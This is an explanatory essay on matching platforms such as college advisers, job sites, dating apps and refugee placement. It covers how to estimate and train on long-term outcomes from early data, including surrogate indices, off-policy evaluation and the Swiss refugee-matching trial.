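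A place at a suitable college is only an early sign of a good outcome. In another Chilean experiment, Justine Hastings, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman (2015) showed applicants what past graduates of different degrees had earned, which applicants were free to ignore. Poorer students became less likely to choose degrees with low returns.

Information doesn't always change what people do. Higher Ed Dive describes a large US trial of efforts to get high-achieving students from low-income families to apply to more selective colleges. The efforts had an "extremely small" effect on the quality of the colleges that Black and Hispanic students attended, and otherwise left enrolment patterns unchanged. Part of the difference from Chile may be that applicants there can act on a warning immediately by adding a line to a form, while Americans usually have to complete another application.

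### When colleges pay for attention

The United States has no national algorithm for assigning college places, so many students use commercial software to decide where to apply. More than 40% of high school students have access to Naviance. For each college, it shows the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from the student's own school, if there have been enough of them.

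In *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale*, Mulhern (2021) found that Naviance changes where students apply and enrol. Because Naviance shows a college's admissions data only when enough schoolmates have applied there, she could compare colleges just above and just below that cutoff. Students favoured colleges whose data they could see, especially if the data suggested they would get in. Naviance increased attendance at four-year colleges, particularly among lower-income students, but discouraged applications to selective colleges where students' chances looked poor.

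This can help a student who wrongly believes a good college is out of reach. It can also steer her away from an equally good one that too few of her schoolmates have tried.

In 2022, the news site The Markup reported that colleges could pay to advertise to students inside Naviance. These payments create a financial motive that public school assignment lacks. A college gains from an advertisement if a student enrols, even if she later drops out. If one college makes $20,000 from each extra student and another makes $5,000, the first can afford to spend four times as much to attract each one, even if its graduates do worse. Mulhern's study shows that the admissions data displayed in the software can affect where students go, but they may give advertisements much less attention.

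Students can now also ask an AI chatbot where to apply. An AI adviser could ask a student what she wants from college, estimate her chances of admission, and compare how similar students fared at each college. To test whether this helps, researchers could offer the adviser to a random half of applicants, then compare the two halves by how many were still enrolled after two years and how they were doing after ten.

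AI advisers are less likely to cause a flood of applications under deferred acceptance than in the job market, because each pupil submits a single list and a longer list doesn't raise her priority anywhere. They could still help pupils write essays for selective schools. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* reports that Manhattan / Hunter Science High School in New York gave the maximum score of 400 to everyone who submitted an essay, so pupils would gain nothing from that help there.

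Who pays for the adviser may matter more. If colleges paid it for each student who enrolled, it would have the same conflict of interest as an advertisement. The conflict would also be harder for students to notice, because a recommendation during a conversation doesn't look like an advertisement.

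## Estimating ten-year effects from early data

A job site that changes its ranking algorithm every month will have used 120 versions by the time anyone can see how this year's users fared over ten years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms typically test a change for three days to three months. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a job marketplace's one-week test of a new way to rank job seekers.

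A platform can estimate ten-year effects by following people for ten years or by predicting their outcomes from early measurements.

### Following people for ten years

The most reliable method is to assign users to algorithms at random now and find out later how they are doing. Platforms already randomise for their short tests, so this step takes little extra work. But a site that wants to compare the ten-year outcomes of two algorithms in 2036 has to assign users to them at random in 2026 and record who got which.

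The study also has to be large, because people's earnings vary widely for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Suppose a new recommender raises earnings over ten years by $2,400 per user, and the standard deviation of ten-year earnings is $200,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about 110,000 people in each group. If the same recommender raises the share of users in permanent work at six months from 40% to 44%, they would need fewer than 2,500 people in each group to detect that increase.

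Many people won't agree to take part in a trial. Bied and colleagues invited 102,314 job seekers to their first French trial and 150,000 to their second, and only about a fifth enrolled each time. At that rate, a study that needed 220,000 participants would have to invite over a million people. Those who agree may also be unusually keen to find work, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

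Surveys can cover things that official records don't, such as whether a couple is happy. But some people stop answering, which can bias a comparison between algorithms. Suppose a dating app tests a new algorithm against its old one, and 30% of the couples in each group are still together ten years later. In both groups, 60% of these couples answer the survey. Among separated couples, 60% answer in the new algorithm's group, perhaps because more of them still use the app, and 40% answer in the old algorithm's group. The survey would then show 30% of the new group still together and 39% of the old group, although the algorithms did equally well.

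In *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues tested the effect of teaching job seekers to use LinkedIn in a randomised trial, and checked whether the two groups answered follow-up surveys at different rates. The rates were similar after six and twelve months, but in a ten-year study they would have much more time to diverge.

Official records lose track of fewer people than surveys do. Tax records show earnings, education records show degrees, and civil registers show marriages and divorces. But they usually miss people who move abroad and couples who live together without marrying.

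To use these records, a platform has to identify its users to somebody. This is especially sensitive for a dating app, because a list of its users can reveal people's sexual orientation, or that a married person was looking for another partner. The platform could reduce the risk by sending a national statistics office only names and test groups, and getting back only the average result for each group. Users should still have to agree to this.

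*Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) shows that workers revise the career histories on their profiles over time. A job site that prefers to use its own users' profiles might therefore miss a bad job that someone took on its recommendation and later deleted.

Even if a ten-year study were perfect, the platform would probably have replaced the algorithm it tested years before it ended. The study's findings about which early results tend to lead to good careers or relationships would stay useful for longer, because the platform could use those early results to judge newer algorithms.

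### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for estimating long-term effects from early data. The method combines several surrogates, which are early measures that stand in for a later outcome, into one prediction. It uses two datasets, neither of which is enough by itself.

| | Early measures | Ten-year outcome | Who got the new algorithm |
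|---|---|---|---|
| Historical data | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Experiment | Recorded | Not yet known | Recorded |

Let *S* be the early measures, such as employment and pay after six months. Let *X* be what the platform knew about people beforehand, such as their age and previous earnings, and let *Y* be the long-run outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome of people in the historical data who had the same early results and the same background:

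h(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Researchers estimate this from the historical data, often with an ordinary regression. They then use it to predict the outcome of everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the two groups:

estimated effect = E[h | treated] − E[h | control]

Suppose a recommender raises the share of users in permanent work after six months from 40% to 44%. Suppose also that in the historical data, people with permanent work at six months went on to earn $60,000 more over ten years than similar people without it. After six months, the platform can estimate the ten-year effect as 0.04 × $60,000, or $2,400 per user.

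The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- **Random assignment.** The two groups in the experiment were alike to begin with, apart from chance. (The method also works if researchers can adjust for every relevant difference.)
- **Surrogacy.** The early measures carry the whole effect. Among people with the same early results and the same background, those who had the new algorithm will on average earn no more and no less than those who didn't.
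- **Comparability.** The historical relation still holds, so people in the experiment will do as well as past users with the same early results and background.

A platform can guarantee random assignment by running the experiment properly. But Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets can't show whether the assumptions all hold.

### How the $2,400 could be wrong

In every row of the table below, the platform sees the same rise from 40% to 44% and predicts the same gain of $2,400.

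| What is really happening | True effect per user |
|---|---|
| Permanent work raises ten-year earnings by $60,000 | +$2,400 |
| It raises them by $20,000, and ambition explains the rest of the gap | +$800 |
| It is worth half as much to today's workers as to past ones | +$1,200 |
| The new algorithm leads to worse permanent jobs, worth $50,000 on average instead of $60,000 | −$2,000 |

Ambitious workers may be more likely both to find permanent work and to earn well in any job. If so, part of the $60,000 gap reflects ambition, which the recommender doesn't change. Comparing people with the same background helps only if the records capture ambition, for example through earlier promotions.

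The historical relation between early results and long-run outcomes can also change. Ten-year earnings can only be measured for people who were looking for work in 2016 or earlier. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists what has to stay similar between an earlier group and the current one, including the people, their early results, and the link between those results and the outcome. Its examples are outcomes that take 30 to 90 days, and much more can change in a decade.

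The $60,000 could also include the effects of later help. Suppose employers in the past sent permanent staff on expensive training courses in their third year. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that the index would count the resulting pay rises as effects of the early success, and so would tend to exaggerate the effect of a new treatment.

In the last row of the table, the prediction has the wrong sign. For every 100 users, 44 permanent jobs worth an extra $50,000 each add $2.2 million, which is less than the $2.4 million added by 40 jobs worth an extra $60,000 each. A drop of more than about 9% in the jobs' value is enough to make the recommender do more harm than good.

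Another problem is that the recommender keeps running after the six months. On a job site, people who have found work may stop seeing recommendations, while those still searching continue to receive them. The early results miss any effect of these later recommendations. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the surrogate approach to allow for this, since companies intend changes to their algorithms to last.

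### When better early results lead to worse outcomes

The last row is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an early measure, and people with better early results generally do better later, but the treatment makes the later outcome worse. Athey and colleagues describe a similar risk in advertising. Clicks on an informative advertisement may predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people who have no interest in buying.

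The paradox can occur even if the jobs are as good as before. Suppose half of a site's users are new to the labour market, and permanent work raises their earnings over ten years by $100,000. The other half are experienced and gain only $10,000. A new algorithm raises the share of experienced users who get permanent work by 12 percentage points but lowers the share of newcomers who do by four. The overall share rises by four points, and permanent work benefits everyone who gets it, but average ten-year earnings fall by $1,400.

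A site that knew which users were new could avoid this mistake by including experience in *X*, but it couldn't adjust for a difference between the groups that it had never recorded. Such unrecorded differences are one reason why, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes, even a strong correlation between an early measure and the outcome doesn't make the measure a good surrogate.

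*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better early results must go with better long-run outcomes, and the treatment must not worsen the early results. Treated people must then do at least as well in the long run as untreated people with the same early results. This last condition is the hardest to verify because nobody can check it directly until the long-run outcomes are known.

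Most experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought effects rarely change sign over time. They named changes to content quality as one exception. For example, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Changing whom an app recommends is probably more like changing the quality of a feed than the colour of a button. The experts were also discussing business outcomes such as user activity and revenue. An early rise in activity may be a fairly good guide to later activity, but a worse guide to whether users are happily married.

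The risk grows once staff try to raise the early measure. One workshop participant described a company that finds that day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Pushing Tinder users towards a Spark could similarly stop Sparks from predicting dates.

### How well the index has predicted real outcomes

Researchers can test the index on old experiments by hiding the long-run results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County in the late 1980s, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access to the programme and excluded 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

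The index is based on data from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations and ignores which of them had been in the programme. It predicts Riverside's nine-year result from Riverside's early quarters of data.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Predicted nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.9 points | +1.1 points |
| 3 | +10.4 points | +4.2 points |
| 6 | +11.7 points | +6.1 points |
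| 12 | +10.8 points | +6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was almost exactly right, whereas assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The earnings prediction was also close, at $239 per quarter against an actual $249.

The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which the index used as data, so part of its accuracy was guaranteed. But its prediction was also close for the remaining 30 quarters, implying an average effect of about 5.0 points when the true figure was about 5.3.

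A bigger concern is that nobody could have known in 1990 that six quarters of data would be enough. Someone who stopped after three would have underestimated the effect by a third. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have worked in past studies.

The comparability assumption also failed a formal test. People in Riverside had slightly less work over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because an error shared by everyone cancels out when researchers subtract one Riverside group from the other. Even so, the estimate relied heavily on both assumptions. Without surrogacy, the data were compatible with anything from a fall in employment of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, and without comparability, the range ran from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of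 19.4.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 experiments in which Netflix compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63-day results about 95% of the time.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the full results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right just as often. (The index predicted no effect about 86.5% of the time, which would limit agreement to 92.5%, so one of these figures must be slightly off.) More usefully, 79% of the versions that the index favoured also had a significant benefit after two months. The index favoured 65% of all the versions with such a benefit,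 and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

These are good results for a company choosing between versions of a film recommender. But ten years is almost 60 times as long as 63 days. Netflix was also using early values of a measure to predict the average of the same measure, whereas a dating app would have to use messages to predict marriages.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a harder test of the index, using nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming in poorer countries. The trials followed people for five to 20 years. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index typically underestimated it by 0.05 to 0.06, or about half.

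Bernard and colleagues built each index from the trial's own control group, so the historical and experimental data were about as comparable as possible. They think the main problem was that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. Similarly, an index based on third-grade test scores would have missed the effect of Boston's preschools on college attendance.

They also found no sign that the index was less biased when the early measures predicted the outcome well. So a platform can't assume that its index is unbiased just because it predicts users' long-run outcomes accurately.

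Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. I think this is too optimistic for a single decision. The errors varied between estimates by about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average effect, so some estimates would still be too high. A recommender that leads people to worse jobs could do harm even when the index shows a benefit.

| Test | Early data | Outcome | Result |
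|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN | 18 months | Employment over nine years | 6.1 points predicted, 6.4 actual |
| Netflix | 14 days | Average over 63 days | Found 65% of the beneficial versions |
| Nine trials | Earlier survey rounds | Various, after 5 to 20 years | About half of the average effect |

### Building the index from past experiments

Many of the workshop experts doubted that ordinary historical data could meet the assumptions. Someone with a lot of free time, for example, may use a service heavily both this week and next year, without one causing the other. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods based on ordinary user data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong.

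The experts preferred to learn from past experiments. If changes that raised an early measure by 1% usually raised the long-run outcome by 0.5%, a company can apply the same ratio to its next change. Netflix built a measure this way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company then used 123 old tests to compare the new measure with its existing one. The new measure led to better decisions, so Netflix adopted it and has since applied it to 257 tests.

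Chance can make an early measure seem to predict a later one better than it does. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will look better on both measures even if the change being tested did nothing. A company can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then comparing the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other.

The main obstacle for matching platforms is that they don't have 123 experiments that lasted ten years. Even a few would help. Sigerson and colleagues say a company can't validate a surrogate index without some long experiments, and they conclude that there is "no substitute" for running them well.

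### Learning from people who already used a service

Researchers can sometimes use historical data that also record who received the treatment. *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) describes a method by Athey, Chetty and Imbens that uses such data. Unlike the surrogate index, this method allows for the possibility that a treatment affects the outcome in ways that the early measures miss.

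Suppose some people were already using the job recommender ten years ago. The table gives invented figures for what they and other job seekers earned over those ten years.

| | In permanent work at six months | Not in permanent work at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Used the recommender | $290,000 | $240,000 |
| Didn't use it | $300,000 | $240,000 |

Today's experiment shows that 44% of people with the recommender find permanent work, compared with 40% of those without it. Their predicted average earnings are then:

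with the recommender: 0.44 × $290,000 + 0.56 × $240,000 = $262,000

without it: 0.40 × $300,000 + 0.60 × $240,000 = $264,000

The estimated effect is a loss of $2,000, whereas the surrogate index would have predicted a gain. The loss is the correct estimate if the recommender leads people to worse permanent jobs.

This method assumes that, after researchers account for early results and background, people who chose to use the recommender don't differ from non-users in other ways that affect earnings. It also works only for a treatment that some people received ten years ago. It could therefore help a platform decide whether to show one suggestion a day or an endless list, since apps have used both for years, but it can't help with an algorithm written last month.

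Other recent methods try to repair the surrogate index itself. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method for correcting bias from hidden traits such as ambition. It depends on finding suitable indirect signs of the trait, which on a job site might be how early people start applying or whether they take evening classes. In a test on Job Corps, a US training programme, the method recovered the results of the real experiment even when hidden traits biased the standard index.

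*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range of possible effects instead of a single figure when surrogacy may fail. In the job example, the recommender might change the later earnings of people who have the same status at six months. According to a formula from Athey and colleagues, lowering those earnings by $2,400 over ten years would cancel the whole predicted gain. That is only $240 a year, so a platform would need strong evidence about job quality before relying on the prediction.

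Some companies now test changes on users simulated by language models, which can give an answer in minutes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains why this makes long-run effects harder to estimate. Simulated clicks are a proxy for real clicks, which are themselves a proxy for the long-run outcome, and each step can introduce errors.

### What matching platforms have published

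LinkedIn has come closest to publishing an analysis of this kind. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (2021) describes how its job marketplace uses a "predicted confirmed hire" to judge experiments before the real hires are known. According to Ask The Headhunter, a blog critical of the company, LinkedIn records a confirmed hire when someone applies for a job on the site and later adds that employer to their profile. Ordinary tests based on predictions produce too many false positives, according to the paper, which explains how to adjust for this.

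A hire is a much better outcome to predict than a click, but it is only the start of a job. LinkedIn also continued to use measures from much earlier in the hiring process. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) counts a job search as successful if the user applies for a job, saves one or sets up an alert.

No job platform seems to have published an estimate of its algorithm's effect on careers over ten years, and no dating app seems to have published a surrogate index for relationships. *Evaluating for the Long Term* lists no author affiliations with a dating app or a job site.

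Public employment services could probably be the first to do this. Where the law allows, they could link old job-search records to a decade of earnings, build an index, and test it on experiments they have already run.

Dating apps would first have to collect data that links messages to marriages, because their own records usually leave out marriages and surveys of couples leave out the messages that came before. An app could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them even if they delete their accounts, then survey them after three months, one year, five years and ten years. By the end of 2027, it could check how well the three-month answers predicted who was still together after a year.

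Those predictions might be weak. In the 43 studies of couples that Joel and her colleagues pooled, people's early views of their relationship explained at most 18% of the variation in its quality at the end of the study. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index based on weak predictors can produce deceptively narrow margins of error, because the predictions vary much less than people's actual outcomes. An app's data could therefore seem to show very clearly that a new algorithm had helped couples, even if the index barely predicted which of them would last.

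## Training a matching algorithm on delayed outcomes

Training an algorithm on long-run outcomes is harder than comparing two finished algorithms. A comparison requires only the average outcome for each group of users, while training requires outcomes for a large number of individual pairings so that the algorithm can learn which ones turn out well.

### Late, missing and ambiguous labels

If a dating app counted a match as a success only after the couple had been together for five years, then in December 2026 it could learn only from people who met by December 2021.

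Many outcomes are never recorded. Suppose 10% of introductions lead to a relationship among both younger and older users, but 60% of the younger couples answer the app's survey and only 20% of the older ones do. If the algorithm counts missing answers as failures, the measured success rates are 6% and 2%. Introductions between younger people then appear to work three times as well, though the difference comes entirely from who answers the survey. The company can correct this by dividing each rate by the share of couples in that group who answer, which gives 10% for both. It could estimate those shares by phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

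The third problem is that users leave both when they find someone and when they give up. Suppose the app looks back at 100 women like Mia who were introduced to someone like Leo, and 100 who were introduced to someone like Raj. Three months after the introductions, it finds the following (the numbers are invented).

| Introduced to someone like | Left with a partner | Left because they gave up | Still using the app |
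|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Raj | 5 | 20 | 75 |

Leo is a much better introduction for Mia than Raj. But if the algorithm treats every exit as a failure, it scores Leo at 60% and Raj at 75%, so it shows her Raj. It also penalizes every other man who shares the traits that make Leo a good match, such as living nearby or wanting children. More data would only reinforce the error. Training only on people who stayed wouldn't help either, because that would exclude all 35 successes.

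The app could ask people why they are leaving and use the answers to interpret the exits of those who don't answer. Suppose 80% of leavers who had exchanged phone numbers with someone have a partner, compared with 10% of those who had gone a month without a reply. The app could then count an unexplained exit as 0.8 of a success in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Researchers who build algorithms to maximise retention are mostly concerned with users who leave because they get too few matches. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which uses data from a large dating platform, calls retention "the ultimate goal for the majority of platforms" and argues that people with too few matches tend to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on a job-matching platform whose old ranking favoured people who were already likely to match. The new ranking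 gives more opportunities to people who may quit because they have so few matches.

Training on retention probably helps people whom the old ranking neglected, since someone who never gets a match has little reason to stay. Retention becomes a poor measure of users' interests once they have a real chance of finding a partner or a job, because success then lowers retention as much as failure does.

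### Updating a forecast as feedback arrives

An algorithm doesn't have to choose between waiting years for the outcome and settling for the first click. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, proposed a method that forecasts the final outcome and revises the forecast as more feedback arrives. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed it further in a longer paper with the same main title. (A "bandit" problem is one in which software has to choose repeatedly between options while still learning how good they are.)

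In a simplified version, a dating app wants couples to last a year. In its old records, 200 of 1,000 introductions led to a date within a month, 60 of those couples were still together after three months, and 36 after a year. The app therefore estimates an 18% chance of lasting a year for couples who go on a date, and 60% for those still together after three months. It then tries a new kind of introduction 1,000 times.

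| Time since the introductions | What the app sees | Forecast of couples who last a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing yet | 36 |
| One month | 250 dates | 250 × 0.18 = 45 |
| Three months | 50 couples still together | 50 × 0.60 = 30 |

The new introductions look better than usual after one month but worse than usual after three. An app whose only training label was whether an introduction led to a date would have kept making these introductions.

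The full method also tracks how uncertain each forecast is. After only ten introductions, the forecast would stay close to the historical average, and it would move further from it as evidence built up. The method differs from a surrogate index because it treats the early signs as imperfect clues, which the final outcome eventually overrides.

Spotify developed the method for podcasts. It wanted to recommend shows that people would keep returning to over 60 days, but its existing system had to wait 60 days to learn anything about a new show. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations using real listening records. Software that learned only from whether people came back the next day kept making serious mistakes. Software that waited the full 60 days did about as badly until the first results came in. The updating method did almost as well as software given the 60-day results in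 advance when it started from patterns in older shows, but no better than waiting when it started without them.

Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. The average number of days people listened to a recently released show in the 60 days after it appeared on their screen rose by over 50%. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows.

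Spotify's score multiplies the chance that someone tries a podcast by the number of days they can be expected to listen if they do. A dating app could similarly multiply the chance of a mutual like by the chance that the match lasts. But each podcast in Spotify's data had at least 2,400 listeners, while even a very popular dater will have only a few serious relationships, so a dating app would have to learn about types of pairing instead of individuals. Spotify's method also assumes that a recommendation to one user doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which is reasonable for podcasts but false for partners and jobs.

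### Learning from an old algorithm's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new algorithm would have performed, using records of what an old one did. If the old algorithm showed a vacancy to one in 100 similar people and the new one would show it to one in ten, each person who saw it under the old algorithm counts ten times. This method doesn't require early results to predict later ones. But a few heavily weighted people can greatly change the estimate, especially when the outcome varies as much as ten-year earnings do.

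Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduce this noise by splitting the long-run outcome into two parts:

long-run outcome = what early results predict + what depends on the recommendation itself

A surrogate index in effect treats the second part as zero. In the earlier job-site example, the 40% of users in permanent work at six months earned $300,000 over ten years and the rest earned $240,000, for an overall average of $264,000. The new recommender raises that share to 44%.

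1. The method gives past users in permanent work a weight of 44/40, or 1.1, and everyone else a weight of 56/60, or about 0.93. The weighted average is $266,400, a gain of $2,400.
2. A separate model, trained on the same records, estimates how earnings differ between recommended vacancies when early results are the same. Suppose it finds that the permanent jobs the new software favours pay $10,000 less over ten years. This takes off 0.44 × $10,000, or $4,400.
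3. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of $2,000 per user.

The estimate is right on average if recommendations affect the long-run outcome only through the early results, or if the second model correctly predicts the differences between vacancies. Unlike a method that needs people to have used the recommender ten years ago, this one can evaluate a recommender written last month, as long as the old one sometimes suggested the same vacancies. Saito and colleagues also use the estimate for training, repeatedly adjusting the ranking to raise the estimated long-run outcome.

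They tested the method on real data from a music streaming service, where about four million people each received one of three recommendation algorithms. The method used the first week's data to estimate streaming in the third week, and the next-best method's errors were 9% to 15% larger. This is a modest improvement, and three weeks is a short period for measuring a long-term outcome.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) adapts off-policy evaluation to settings where both sides must agree to a match. It uses first signs of interest as an intermediate label, and its tests include experimental data from a real job-matching platform.

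| Work | Where it was tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Impatient Bandits* | Podcasts | Listening over 60 days |
| Saito and colleagues | Music streaming | Streams in the third week |
| *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* | Job matching | Matches |
| *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* | Dating | Retention |
| *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* | Job matching | Retention |

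Lasting enjoyment is the most delayed of the goals that don't sound commercial, and the two methods that aim for it come from media. The work on matching aims only for a match or for retention.

### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Refugee placement is the clearest case of using an algorithm to match people according to a life outcome. Governments decide where many refugees live, and some track their employment for years afterwards. Officials have often assigned places more or less at random, so the records show how similar people fared in different places.

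Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed a method with three stages:

1. **Modelling.** Machine-learning models predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, based on characteristics such as age, nationality and language.
2. **Mapping.** The software combines the predictions for each family, because families move together. If two adults have chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one finds work is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.
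3. **Matching.** An optimiser assigns families to locations so that the average chance is as high as possible and no location receives more cases than it has places for.

The limit on places matters because the best location for one family may suit another family even better. For example, if Geneva and Zurich have one place each, Geneva may be the best location for the first family but suit the second even better because they speak French.

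| | Chance of work in Geneva | Chance of work in Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| First family | 50% | 40% |
| Second family | 45% | 15% |

If the first family goes to its best location, the second goes to Zurich, and their average chance is 32.5%. Swapping them raises the average to 42.5%, because the second family gains 30 percentage points while the first loses 10.

In simulations, the method raised refugees' employment rate at 90 days from 34% to 48% in the United States, and their employment rate in the third year from 15% to 26% in Switzerland.

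These gains were estimated by the same models that had chosen the locations, which can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose a refugee has a 20% chance of finding work in each of the 26 Swiss cantons, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the 26 predictions will be about 30% on average, so the software will predict a gain of ten points that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulated refugee system in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of about 60%.

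Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by looking at US refugees who had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. On the original data, this gave an estimated gain of 14.2 points, close to the models' 13.2, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the same approach gave 4.3 points against the models' 8.4, and the interval again included zero. Other methods gave estimates closer to the models'. These results offer some reassurance that the gains are real, but their size remains very uncertain.

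### What happened in the Swiss trial

A randomised trial has since provided much better evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,000 cases (single refugees or families) that Switzerland placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For a random half of the cases, placement officers saw the algorithm's choice of canton, and for the rest they saw a random choice that followed the usual rules. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received, and the officers followed about 97% of the recommendations.

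The two halves had separate but identical sets of places, so the algorithm couldn't succeed by filling the strongest job markets first. It also had to place cases one at a time. To avoid using up places that later arrivals would need more, it simulated future arrivals and chose the canton that least disrupted their likely placements.

| Outcome | Usual procedure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
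| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 points |
| An adult in work after three years | 47.7% | +5.2 points |
| An adult had kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 points |
| An adult had a permanent contract after three years | 34.7% | +4.5 points |
| An adult had worked at any time | 60.9% | +2.3 points (not significant) |

The algorithm seems to have led to steadier work rather than just more short jobs. It was also cheap, at an assumed running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult.

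The simulation had predicted that the share of refugees with work in their third year would be 11 percentage points higher. The closest comparable figure in the trial was 4.6 points. The trial's rules were much stricter. Each canton had to receive a fixed share of each major nationality group, which largely stopped the algorithm from sending more French speakers to French-speaking cantons. The algorithm also had no data on refugees' education or previous occupation.

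The pandemic showed a weakness of training on delayed outcomes. The models were trained on data from the job market before COVID-19, and although the team retrained them about every quarter, three-year results from the pandemic weren't available in time. The algorithm had no clear effect on refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, it raised the share of months in work by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result is close to the 3.0 points the models predicted under the trial's rules.

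Faster feedback might have helped, and Bansak and colleagues recommend trying early proxies, but their own results show how difficult this could be. First-year employment would have looked like an excellent proxy, because in the older Swiss data, people who had work at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have it at the end of their third. In the trial, however, employment in the two groups was almost the same throughout the first year, and the gap opened only later. An official who judged the trial by first-year employment would probably have abandoned an algorithm that worked.

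Other deployments have produced less evidence. An American resettlement agency has used the software, called GeoMatch, since 2023. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* says that staff found the software improved their work and that the agency was still collecting employment data. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* says the software also helps staff avoid sending too many people to one place at once.

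Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports warnings from researchers and journalists that the Dutch pilot risks discrimination and hasn't delivered the promised matches between refugees and places where they can find work. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* uses documents released under freedom-of-information law to examine the pilot's effects on refugees' rights. These concerns are about how the Dutch system works in practice, so the Swiss trial can't settle them.

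Swiss officials consider refugees' wishes about where they are placed only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs, and the law restricts moving to another canton later. The 2018 paper notes that nobody had systematic data on refugees' preferences, but suggests that an algorithm could give weight to both preferences and predicted employment.

The choice of employment as the target also matters. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) simulated GeoMatch with German survey data and found that the gains differed substantially when the target was social integration instead. In the Swiss trial, a family that found work would count as a success even if it was unhappy in a canton where it knew nobody.

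### Pushing a proxy too hard

A platform that can't wait three years for outcome data will train its algorithm on a proxy and run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a dating app trains its algorithm to produce long conversations, which are similar to the Sparks that Tinder counts. In some of these conversations, two people are getting to know each other, and 20% of those conversations lead to a relationship. In the others, people enjoy chatting but never meet. The table shows what might result from every 1,000 introductions.

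| How hard the app pushes | Getting to know each other | Banter | All long conversations | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Gently | 60 | 70 | 130 | 12 |
| Hard | 40 | 160 | 200 | 8 |

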